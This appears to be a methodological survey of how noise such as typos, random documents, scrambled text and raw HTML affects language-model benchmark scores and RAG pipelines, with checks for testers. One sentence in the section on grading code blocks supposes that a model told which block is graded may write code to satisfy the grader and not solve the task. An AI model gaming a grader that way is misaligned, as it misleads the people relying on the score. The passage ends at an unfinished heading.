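One gain remained when the researchers used a second new instruction, which asked for a short answer and told the model to say "Unsure about answer" if it wasn't sure. Qwen2.5's score rose from 76.13% to 78.35% as the number of random documents went from none to fourteen. The paper calls this a residual effect and notes that the other models don't show it, but doesn't explain it. If the researchers used 10,000 questions, as in the original experiment, the gain amounts to 222 questions, which is too many to be due to chance.

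A plausible explanation is that Qwen2.5 output "Unsure about answer" less often when the context was longer, but this is a guess because the paper breaks down errors only for the two Llama models. The instruction mattered more than the noise. With the golden document alone, Qwen2.5 scored 87.06% with the plainer instruction, 11 points more than with the one that allowed the "unsure" response.

Other work also contradicts the idea that random documents generally help. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that they can sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models, by much more than the loss in the reproduction with its final settings. A tester therefore can't assume that random documents are harmless either.

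### Typos that seemed to help Claude Haiku

Spelling errors can produce the same kind of illusion. In a small experiment, testers added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and gave the tasks to Anthropic models. As the typo rate rose to 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for the larger model, Claude Opus, but rose by 22% for the smaller one, Claude Haiku.

The error rate appears to be per character. At 16%, the testers' sample text had errors in 12 of its 24 words, including "jjmuups" for "jumps" and "pufpoar" for "purposes". That is far above the human typo rate, which they put at about 3%. They found the models mostly robust up to that 3% level.

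Both models' replies became shorter as typos increased. Reply length is a rough measure of effort, so this is evidence against the idea that Haiku gains from typos because harder-to-read text makes it try harder. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 both did better with typos on BigCodeBench, but small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families did not. Typos made Haiku worse on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond. A gain limited to one family of models on one benchmark suggests a peculiarity in how those models interact with that benchmark.

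Haiku's accuracy seemed to rise with the typo rate because the grader ran only the last block of code in each reply. The testers saw in the logs that Haiku often wrote several blocks, but that it switched to one in about 20% of cases as the typo rate rose. When they graded all the blocks, its accuracy no longer rose with the typos.

These invented replies show how the result depends on which block the grader runs:

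| Reply | First block | Last block | Longest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct function, then a short example of its use | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A faulty function, then a longer, corrected one | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A correct function and nothing else | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Graders use different, reasonable rules to choose which block of code to take from a model's answer. BigCodeBench's official grader takes the longest block that is valid Python, while Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, takes the first block. The testers had to insert typos and could use neither program, so they wrote their own. They found that changing only the grader could move Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a difference at least as large as the apparent gain from typos.

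Grading every code block also has a drawback, because if one passing block is enough, a model that offers several attempts gets several chances to pass. The tester can instead tell the model which block will be graded, but that also reveals that this is a test, and the model may then write code to satisfy the grader instead of solving the task.

### Correct answers to unreadable questions

A score that hardly changes under heavy noise can also mislead. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) damaged tasks until people could no longer read them, and the models still solved some. The tasks were 20 old programming puzzles from LeetCode, the 20 newest on the site in March 2025, and 20 problems from MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems published in 2021. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3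 and GPT-4o-mini. All of them came out before March 2025, so their training data almost certainly didn't include the new puzzles.

Sendyka and colleagues damaged each task by adding typos, by deleting words or by cutting off the end, at ten levels of severity each. A program ran the models' code on two or three test cases per puzzle. These are the averages over the five models:

| | Old LeetCode | New LeetCode | MATH |
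|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the undamaged tasks | 61% | 33% | 61% |
| Damage level at which accuracy halves | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Above level 0.7, the models solved old puzzles in 122 of 900 attempts and new puzzles in none of 900. The new puzzles were harder to begin with, but if accuracy had fallen by the same proportion in both sets, the models would still have solved new puzzles in about 65 attempts.

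For comparison, four researchers with strong coding and mathematics skills looked at samples and estimated which tasks they could still understand. They considered every programming puzzle above level 0.5 and every MATH problem above level 0.4 impossible. They didn't try to solve the tasks, so their estimates are only a rough guide to what a person could do.

The damaged puzzles often kept a recognisable detail. In one, almost every word was gibberish, but the required running time, O(log (m + n)), was intact, which is probably enough to identify a famous puzzle about the median of two sorted arrays. Another broke off after "Given a signed 32-bit integ", before the instruction, and all five models correctly wrote code to reverse the integer's digits.

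A model could get such results by repairing the text very well. To test this, Sendyka and colleagues wrote a new question in the style of the median puzzle, asking which of two arrays has more elements. All five models solved the clean version. When the text was garbled, three of them answered the median puzzle instead, and the other two wrote something unrelated.

Memory interfered even with a legible question. When asked for the separate medians of two unsorted arrays, all five models wrote code to find the single median of two sorted arrays.

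The experiment has only 20 tasks in each set. The old puzzles were the first 20 in their collection, which are probably among the most widely copied, so other old benchmarks may show a weaker effect. The evidence from MATH is also weaker because it has no fresh problems for comparison. One of the paper's examples of a question that lacks necessary information breaks off after "Is f(x) = 3^(x²−3)", and the expected answer is "even". The function is even, and a good mathematician might guess the rest of the question.

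RAG tests have the same weakness. Llama3-8B answered about half of NoiserBench's questions without any documents, so a tester could garble the golden document for many of those questions and see no drop in accuracy. Testers can guard against this by asking every question once without documents and reporting separately on the ones the model gets wrong.

### What this implies for NoiserBench

There appears to be no published retest of NoiserBench's word-salad gains, so any explanation of them is inferred. *The Powerless Noise* repeated the experiments with random Wikipedia passages but not the one with random words. The closest later test, by Zhang and colleagues, uses pseudo-words and has no golden document.

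Llama2-13B's suspicious gain on RGB, the largest in Wu and colleagues' results, follows the same pattern as Llama3's gain with random documents. This makes it more likely that the grader couldn't use many of Llama2-13B's replies to the clean prompt. Wu and colleagues identify several other models as instruct or chat versions but call this one only Llama2-13B. If it was a base model, trouble with the answer format would be unsurprising.

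The other seven models' small average gain is similar in size to Qwen2.5's unexplained gain from random documents, and a change of prompt could create or remove it. That is a reason to doubt the gains, but it doesn't prove they are false. Truncation is an unlikely cause for Llama3-8B, because its answers in the printed examples usually start with the letter of the chosen option. Wu and colleagues also report larger gains, of more than 10% on average, when word salad was combined with false documents. The main problem there was presumably that the model relied on the false documents, which a better answer format wouldn't fix.

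Noise can change the form of replies in current models too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with reasoning off, pseudo-words shortened gpt-5.4's replies from an average of 142 tokens to 129. Under a tight length limit, shorter replies alone could raise the score. Their one large average gain, for gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA, also needs checking, because they analysed errors only for gpt-5.4.

### Running the checks

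These checks are worth running in the following order, whether the noise seems to help, to hurt or to do nothing.

Testers should read a random sample of the failed outputs from the clean condition. Fifty are usually enough. If a fault affects a tenth of the failures, a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance of missing it, compared with 12% for a sample of 20. Testers should look for placeholders, refusals, unfinished sentences and correct answers in unexpected words, then count each fault with and without noise.

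When unusable replies count as wrong, measured accuracy is the share of usable replies multiplied by the accuracy among them, so it can rise just because more replies are usable. Suppose a model is right in 85% of its usable replies, with or without noise. If 30% of its replies are unusable in the clean condition and 10% with noise, its score will rise from 59.5% to 76.5%, although it is no better at finding the answer. Leaving out the unusable replies isn't a safe correction, because they may belong to harder questions.

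**2. The tester should vary the prompt and the length limit.** Two prompts and two limits give four combinations, and each should be run with and without noise. At least one prompt should use the model's own chat template and offer no option to refuse. The higher limit should be long enough for nearly all replies to finish. If the effect changes direction between combinations, the report should give all four results, not only the most striking one.

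**3. Regrading the saved replies** takes little compute because the model doesn't have to answer again. It should come after the second check because no grader can recover an answer that the limit cut off. The tester applies a different grading rule, such as another way to pick the code block or a longer list of accepted answers, and recalculates the effect of the noise. A second language model can also extract the answers, but its input shouldn't show which replies came from the noisy condition. The tester should then read the replies for which the two graders' results differ.

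**4. The test should include fresh questions** from the same source as the old ones but dated after the model's training data ends. The puzzles from March 2025 are no longer safe to use, since newer models may have trained on them. Fresh questions may also be harder, so a fair comparison uses the proportion of its accuracy on clean text that the model keeps under noise. If it keeps much more on the old questions, as happened with the old LeetCode puzzles, it is probably recalling some of the answers from training.

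## How much accuracy spelling errors cost

In most controlled tests, typos lower accuracy, and more typos lower it further. The size of the loss is much less certain. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of 0.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 on exam questions with 10 typos per 100 words. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 9.3 points for GPT-5.4, a newer model from the same company, on four other sets of questions with errors in 10% of the words.

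Rates in this section are per word unless otherwise noted. Zhu and colleagues count damaged words rather than typos, which makes little difference at low rates.

### Eighteen open models in twelve languages

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test with MulTypo. They tested nine base models and nine instruction-tuned versions from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), reading comprehension, exam questions, school mathematics and translation. Each prompt normally contained three worked examples. The typo rates were 10%, 40% and 70%. The twelve languages ranged from English and French to Armenian and Tamil, though not every task covered all of them.

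Scores generally fell with each increase in the rate of spelling errors. At a 10% error rate, Qwen's language inference score hardly changed, while its reading comprehension score fell from just over 50 to about 45. At 70%, its mathematics score had dropped from about 40 to 27. The OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points on inference even at 70%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos hurt reasoning more than classification. Points lost are a poor way to compare the two, because a model can get many multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The next table uses their scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4b in English, German, French and Hindi. The last column shows what share of the score above guessing was lost between the lowest and highest typo rates.

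| Task | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos | Guessing | Lost above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 56% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 25 | 29% |
| Exam questions | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 25 | 66% |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 0 | 28% |

By this measure, mathematics lost about as much as reading comprehension and less than the other two tasks. In this one model, at least, the ranking of tasks depends on how the tester expresses the loss.

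The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes. Zhao and colleagues report the loss at a 10% typo rate as a percentage of the clean score, averaged over tasks and languages for the instruction-tuned models. The loss in points follows from their figures:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.4 points (9.9%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) | 2.3 points (3.7%) |
| OLMo | 1.7 points (9.5%) | 2.5 points (7.9%) | 1.7 points (4.3%) |
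| Qwen | 1.7 points (5.7%) | 4.0 points (8.2%) | 2.9 points (5.7%) |

The largest Gemma and OLMo models lost about as many points of accuracy as the smallest. They look more robust when the loss is given as a percentage of the original score, because they started from much higher scores. The loss in points is the better measure of how many extra answers will be wrong.

Other tests also show no simple link between ability and robustness. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 9.79% on a set of reasoning questions, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B's, which fell 1.3 points. The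 other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. The test used 500 requests and a single set of random typos, so the exact ranking could change with another set.

Instruction tuning raised scores on both clean and misspelled questions but didn't shrink the gap between them. The tuned Gemma models' mathematics scores fell from about 48 to 33 at a 40% typo rate. In many cases, tuned models lost at least as many points as their base versions.

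Zhao and colleagues also tried prompts with zero, one, three and five worked examples. Adding up to three examples raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the loss from typos stayed nearly the same.

### Differences between languages

A 10% typo rate lowered Gemma's score by 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 9.7% in Arabic, but raised it by 2.0% in English. Zhao and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of training data and to the script, since scores in French and German did not drop much either.

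The paper describes English as consistently the most robust language, but its results for Qwen don't fit this. Qwen's English score fell by 5.6%, more than its scores in French, German, Russian and Arabic. Its Bengali score fell the most, by 17.5%. A tester therefore can't assume that a language's result for one model family will hold for another.

Gemma was more robust to typos when translating from English than when translating into it. The typos were in the source text, which was English in the first case and the other language in the second.

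Zhao and colleagues also gave the Qwen3 models problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, in five languages. Accuracy again tended to fall as typos increased, and it fell more in Russian and especially Bengali. Each language had only 60 problems, so one answer changes the score by 1.7 points.

### Typos in second-language English

People who write English as a second language may make typos as well as grammatical mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested whether the two losses add up. They used a program called Trans-EnV to rewrite questions in the style of beginners with eight different first languages, and then added MulTypo's errors. If the losses add up, the score with both changes should be:

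expected score = score with second-language English + score with typos − clean score

The next table applies this to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, at the 70% typo rate. The second-language scores are averages over the eight first languages.

| Model | Clean | Typos, 10% | Typos, 70% | Second-language English | Both | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
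| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 | 29.5 |

For the first three models, the accuracy lost with both changes together is within two points of the sum of the losses from each change alone. Llama-3-8B scored far better with both changes than that sum would imply. Liu and colleagues suggest that once one kind of error has lowered the model's accuracy, it has less accuracy left to lose to the other.

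Llama's clean score is doubtful, though, because it is identical to Qwen's and because the first 10% of typos lowered it by 10.5 points, while the next 30% lowered it by only 4.7. If the true clean score were 10 points lower, most of the discrepancy would disappear. The paper also reports an average discrepancy of 10.8 points for GPT-5.2, but the average calculated from its printed scores is about zero.

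On school mathematics, the loss from combining the two changes was, on average, almost exactly the sum of the losses from each change alone. In multi-turn conversation, which another model graded for quality, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek lost more from the combination than that sum. Adding separately measured losses is thus a reasonable first estimate for questions with fixed answers, but less reliable for open-ended work.

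The second-language rewriting lowered MMLU scores much more than the typos did. GPT-5.2 lost about 15 points. Liu and colleagues chose a beginner's level to make the effect easy to see. Part of the loss may come from questions that a beginner's vocabulary can't express precisely, so 15 points probably overestimates the loss for most second-language writers.

How much the typos themselves lowered scores depended on the task. At the 70% rate, GPT-5.2 lost 4.9 points on MMLU and less than one on AlpacaFarm, where a judge compares the reply with a reference answer. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the reply obeys exact instructions, its score fell from 78.4% to 52.9%. The typos in IFEval damage the instructions, and misreading one detail is enough to fail, while a judge of general quality penalizes such a mistake less.

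### Japanese keyboard and conversion errors

Most people type Japanese on a computer by entering the sounds in Roman letters, which software called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. One wrong key can change the whole conversion. For example, "sanka" can become the word for participation, but "sanak" becomes two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested five kinds of error on eleven models of 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They took 128 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets and changed 10% of the eligible characters or words, with at least one error per question. The answer options stayed clean. These are the average scores in percent on exam questions (JMMLU), everyday knowledge (JCommonsenseQA) and all three sets together:

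| Error | JMMLU | JCommonsenseQA | All three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| Two keys swapped | 53.8 | 73.8 | 56.2 |
| One key replaced | 52.1 | 73.0 | 54.2 |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 55.8 | 84.3 | 60.5 |
| English word partly converted to Japanese | 55.7 | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| Full-width letters and digits | 55.8 | 85.0 | 61.0 |

The paper reports a JMMLU average of 49.4% with replaced keys, but the eleven individual scores average 52.1%. The loss is therefore 4.2 points instead of the 6.9 implied by the reported average.

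Swapped and replaced keys lowered accuracy much more on JCommonsenseQA than on JMMLU. JCommonsenseQA questions are probably shorter, so one garbled word would remove a larger share of the information. Accuracy on the clean questions is also higher for JCommonsenseQA, so it can drop further.

Wrong homophones hardly affected accuracy, even when they made a sentence absurd. In one question, the word for "currently" became "original sin", and the model still identified the right game console. The question included the date 2024, so the model didn't need the damaged word. The generator also drew its replacements from a fixed list of homophones, which limited the errors it could introduce. The result therefore doesn't show that models can recover any wrong word from its sound.

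Full-width characters are wider versions of ordinary letters and digits, and people can read them easily. The change of 0.1 points is negligible. One of the reasoning models scored higher on JMMLU in four of the five error conditions than in the clean one. Its replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the gain may come from fewer unfinished answers, as with the false gains from random documents.

### Health questions

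Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reports that scores improved, stayed the same or fell by less than 5% from the original score in 151 of 270 cases (56%). The tests covered a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model for medical text. The tasks were to label the emotion in a tweet, classify a medical abstract and answer a question about a patient's notes.

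The 270 cases also include homophones and missing words, and they count several measures of the same result separately. Each test on a classification task counts as four cases, one each for accuracy, precision, recall and a combination of the last two. Counting each test once leaves 72 tests, 24 of which involve typos. Scores stayed stable or improved in 15 of these 24, and none fell by more than half. With missing words, scores were stable in 8 of 24 tests and fell by more than half in 4.

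Joshi's typo rates are hard to compare with those of other studies. Joshi gives them as 10%, 30% and 50% of characters, but describes a method that selects a share of the words and changes 20% to 50% of the letters in each. The two procedures could damage the text by very different amounts.

A model's score can also rise even though the text has lost information. The dataset classed one abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease. The model first classed it as a tumour, which the grader marked wrong. When the test altered words such as "cancer" and "carcinoma", the model chose digestive disease, which was marked correct.

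### GPT-4 and scrambled sentences

In an earlier test, reported in *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) shuffled the letters within every word of 418 sentences from recent news but left numerals unchanged, so "Jon Rahm won the 2023" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023". They then asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences. It reduced the edit distance, the number of single-character changes separating the text from the original, by about 95%.

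They also asked questions about 346 passages with the scrambled text as evidence. To measure how much GPT-4 could still use, they calculated:

(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with clean text − accuracy with random letters)

A value of 100% means scrambling did not reduce accuracy, and 0% means the scrambled passage was no more useful than one whose letters had been replaced at random. GPT-4 scored 87.8%, so it lost about an eighth of the benefit of readable evidence, even though it could restore scrambled text almost perfectly.

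In the restoration task, the prompt tells the model to repair the text, and the model can write out each restored word and use it to work out the next. In the question-answering task, the model may answer without first writing a clean version. Restoration is also scored over all the characters, so a model can get 95% while missing a name needed to answer a question. The answer options in the question-answering task were clean, which made names such as "Jon Rahm" easier to recognise.

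On algebra problems, full scrambling lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%, with clean worked examples in both cases. GPT-4's result shows that a strong model can often recover scrambled words. But scrambling keeps every letter of a word, whereas a typo can delete or replace one, so the model may still answer a misspelled question less accurately than a clean one, especially when the typo has changed a number.

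### Why the studies disagree

Singh and colleagues contrast the robustness of generative models with the fragility of older models such as BERT. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, also found that modern models can handle many typos. They tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. When they varied the share of words with errors for two models, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words were affected, then fell. With an error in every word, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 30 to 40 points lower.

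Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses at low rates. The comparison is clearest on GSM8K because three of the studies used it:

| Test | Models | Could typos change numbers? | Damage | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 70 typos per 100 words | About 5 to 7 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Open models, 7–8 billion parameters | No | 70 typos per 100 words | About 18 to 19 points |
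| Hu and colleagues | Open models, 7–14 billion parameters | No | Neighbouring key, fixed share of words | 4.2 points |
| Hu and colleagues | The same models | No | Swapped letters, fixed share of words | 1.9 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | Open models, 7–9 billion parameters | Yes | Neighbouring key, 10% of words | 8 to 18 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same models | Yes | Swapped letters, 10% of words | 20 to 28 points |

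Damage to numbers probably accounts for much of the difference, since changing a number can change the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues looked at problems that four open models had solved without typos. After swaps, 77% of the answers became wrong when a typo affected a number, compared with 33% when it didn't.

Errors in numbers also seem to contribute to the loss of accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, swapped letters lowered every open model's accuracy more than neighbouring-key errors did on GSM8K, but not on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Hu and colleagues, who left numbers unchanged, found that swaps did less harm than neighbouring-key errors on GSM8K as well.

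The effect of spelling errors also depends on whether the damaged words are needed for the answer. Zhu and colleagues took mathematics problems containing an irrelevant sentence and put errors either in that sentence or in the part needed for the solution. Errors in the necessary part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while errors in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, which is within the range of chance. None of these studies tests names separately. The closest is Joshi's comparison of medical and other terms, in which scores tended to fall as medical terms made up more of the damaged words.

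Numbers can't explain everything, because a third of the answers changed even when no number was damaged. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the test setup matters too. Zhu and colleagues measured its loss on GSM8K in several experiments, always with errors in 10% of the words:

| Experiment | Questions | Loss from neighbouring keys | Loss from swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 1,000 | 18.0 points | 27.8 points |
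| Control for prompt length | 500 | 5.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Comparison of remedies | 100 | 16 points | 14 points |
| Changes to the model's internal processing | 100 | 38 points | 34 points |

According to the paper, the experiments on remedies used different samples and prompt templates. With this many questions, sampling error alone can't explain the difference between a loss of 1.2 points and one of 27.8, so the prompts or the placement of the errors must have differed in a way that affected the result.

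In the main comparison, spelling errors sometimes reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. With errors in 30% of the words, Llama-3.1-8B answered 50.5% of two-option questions correctly. A person could still read most of this text, since each misspelled word has only one wrong letter. If the errors also fell on option labels or formatting instructions, the grader could have failed to recognise correct answers.

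The number of errors per word also matters. Hu and colleagues found that three errors per word in 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error per word in 50%. The first setting damages fewer words but makes them much harder to recognise.

### Whether reasoning makes up for typos

Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with reasoning turned on and off. Neighbouring-key errors lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points without reasoning and by 1.8 points with it. Random letters lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it.

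Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4:

| Reasoning | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| High | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos. But each score averages only four sets of 100 questions. If typos change about a fifth of the answers, the 5.4-point difference between the two accuracy losses from neighbouring-key typos is about 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance.

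Changed numbers may have contributed to the drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Reasoning can help a model recognise a misspelled word, but it can't restore a number when the wrong one is equally plausible. Changed numbers don't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.4 with high reasoning also lost 19 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Repeating the test with more questions and the numbers left unchanged would show whether the effect is real.

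### What to expect at ordinary typo rates

People mostly make typing errors at rates near the low end of the tested range. The testers who gave Claude misspelled programming tasks estimated the human error rate at about 3%, apparently per character, which would misspell about 14% of five-letter words. Joshi cites an estimate that 14% of health searches contain a typo. If those searches average three words and errors are independent, about 5% of the words are misspelled.

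At 10 typos per 100 words, the models in Zhao and colleagues' size comparison lost between 1.7 and 4.0 points on average. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.6 and 2.0 points on MMLU. Results in Hu and colleagues' test were flat up to 12%. These findings suggest that ordinary typos usually lower a capable model's score by a few points at most, as long as they don't change numbers. The loss can be larger in languages such as Bengali, for models like the weaker ones in the test of user requests, and in tasks that depend on exact instructions.

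*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested heavier damage, with a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions, and all three models lost accuracy. The losses differed enough between models that they might change which one ranked first, so the model with the best score on clean text may not be the best choice if users are likely to send very poor text.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are the most recent OpenAI models in these tests. Stronger models have come out since, but there appears to be no comparable published test of the newest ones. Such a test will need many questions, because small losses are easy to confuse with chance. When Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong, even with the models set to always choose the most likely token. If 10% of answers change this way when a tester adds typos, the measured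 loss in accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 100 questions and about 1 point with 1,000.

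## Testing with real web pages and scanned documents

The typo tests add one kind of error to otherwise clean text. A saved web page mixes several kinds of noise: link addresses, scripts, menus, cookie notices, and tags that mark headings and table cells. A scanned page can have wrong letters, missing table cells and stray formatting commands in the same paragraph. This noise is already in the stored documents, so it can affect the search for relevant text as well as the model's reading of it.

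### Losing the evidence before the model sees it

Most RAG systems for the web run each page through an extractor, cut the result into fixed-length passages and store them. In *Tessera*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the English Wikipedia to trace what happens to the evidence during this process. They had a model quote the fragments of each source page that supported the answer, then looked for those fragments at every later stage.

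The source page supported the answer to 5,883 questions. For 59.5% of them, the evidence reached the model. For 16.5%, the evidence was in the stored passages, but the search left it out of the three passages the model received. For another 20.3%, the evidence fragments no longer appeared word for word in any stored passage, although many survived with different spacing or punctuation.

Extraction did the most harm to tables, losing 16% of the quoted table cells and 44% of the table captions, but only 1% of the fragments from paragraphs. One question was who produced the film *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*. The article's infobox, the box of key facts beside the text, has a list of two producers inside one cell. The extractor dropped the list and left "Produced by" blank, and the model answered with the director's name. The extracted text looked tidy, so a tester who only searched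 it for garbled characters would have missed the error.

*Web2Text* (2018) reports that extractors that deleted too much also made ordinary document search worse, because they removed relevant content along with the clutter.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PixelRAG*, built a system that searches screenshots of web pages instead of extracted text. They also analysed why a text-based system failed on SimpleQA:

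- In 36.6% of the failures, none of the first 100 passages contained the answer.
- In 55.2%, a passage with the answer was among the first 100 but not in the top three, which were the only ones the model received.
- In 8.2%, the model received the evidence and still answered wrongly.

For the question of what day Salvador Dalí's mother died, for example, the search ranked his infobox first and the paragraph with the answer twelfth. Once flattened into text, an infobox is full of names and dates, so it resembles almost any factual question about the person. Accuracy also depended on the extractor. It was 71.6% with Trafilatura and 60.7% with mwparserfromhell, a program made for Wikipedia pages.

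A test that gives the model the document containing the evidence can reproduce only the last kind of failure. The others can also lower accuracy substantially. Hua and colleagues found 715 questions for which one stored passage held all the evidence but the model hadn't received it. When they replaced the third passage given to the model with that one, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%.

### Two findings on raw HTML

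Giving the model the page's HTML would avoid the extractor's losses, since the HTML still contains every table cell and its label. Two research groups tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *HtmlRAG*, concluded that HTML is better than plain text. They took pages from Bing searches, which averaged more than 80,000 tokens each. Over 90% of those tokens were style sheets, scripts, comments and other material that doesn't help to answer a question. They shortened the pages in four steps:

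1. Delete the scripts, style sheets and comments, and clear long attributes from the tags. An attribute is extra information inside a tag, such as a link address.
2. Merge tags that are nested without need and delete empty ones.
3. Divide the pages into blocks of up to 256 words, score each block by its similarity to the question, and delete the lowest-scoring blocks until the rest fits a set length.
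4. Divide what is left into blocks of up to 128 words, score them with a small language model trained for this purpose, and delete again.

The first two steps (cleaning) cut a set of 20 pages from 1.6 million tokens to 135,000. The third step cut it to 8,000 and the fourth to 4,000.

The next table shows the effect of cleaning alone with Llama-3.1-70B and a context of up to 128,000 tokens. Each set had 400 questions, and the scores are the percentages of answers judged correct by string matching.

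| Form of the pages | ASQA | HotpotQA | NQ | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 44.00 | 28.00 | 46.75 | 81.50 | 3.25 |
| Plain text | 59.75 | 41.00 | 59.75 | 93.50 | 8.75 |
| Cleaned HTML | 58.75 | 42.25 | 58.00 | 95.00 | 10.75 |

Raw HTML scored far worse than plain text on every set. One obvious reason is that a 128,000-token context fits only one or two average pages of raw HTML. Cleaned HTML scored within two points of plain text, a difference of at most eight questions, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

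With all four steps and a 4,000-token context, HTML beat the best plain-text or Markdown alternative by 0.5 to 1.25 points on these five sets. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, HTML was ahead on three sets and behind on two.

The trained model in the fourth step seems to account for the lead. When Tan and colleagues left it out, the 70B model scored 1.75 to 6 points lower on every set than it did with plain-text passages chosen by the same similarity model. Their results support careful selection more strongly than they support HTML as a format.

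Wang and colleagues found that HTML lowered accuracy in two experiments reported in the appendix to *PixelRAG*. In the first, they searched extracted text as usual, then replaced each passage with the part of the HTML page it came from. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.8% on SimpleQA and from 59.0% to 56.6% on LiveVQA, a set of questions about news. The HTML increased the average context length from 7,601 to 28,941 characters.

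These losses may be overstated. According to the appendix, Qwen3-VL-4B read the HTML, but the plain-text scores match those of a different model, Qwen3.5-4B. With plain text, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 69.0% and 55.9%. If the appendix is right, the score with HTML falls by 9.2 points on SimpleQA and rises by 0.7 points on the news questions.

In the second experiment, they used HTML for the search as well. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, and the first column gives its accuracy without any documents:

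| Benchmark | No documents | Plain text | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 30.4 | 55.9 | 26.5 |
| NQ-Tables | 24.5 | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| SimpleQA | 7.0 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| MMSearch | 12.7 | 24.7 | 22.3 |
| Encyclopedic VQA | 27.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |

HTML lowered accuracy on every benchmark except Encyclopedic VQA, whose questions are often about facts found in infoboxes. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the space tags take up. A passage of prose was limited to about 1,024 tokens including tags, so an HTML passage contained less of the article. Wikipedia was split into 25.7 million passages as HTML and 15.7 million as plain text.

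In the first experiment, the model could take 65,536 tokens, enough for the average context even if every character had been a token. Lack of space therefore can't fully explain the results. The evidence was usually in the context, but the model had to find it among the tags.

On NQ and NQ-Tables, the model did worse with HTML than with no documents. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the model to answer only from the evidence provided, and the grader counted refusals as wrong. When the model couldn't find the answer among the tags, it may have declined questions it could have answered from memory.

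Wang and colleagues say the search worked about as well with HTML. But they counted a search as successful if any of the three passages came from the right article, whether or not that passage contained the answer. Some of the loss they attribute to reading may therefore come from retrieving the wrong part of the right page.

### How cleaning may reconcile them

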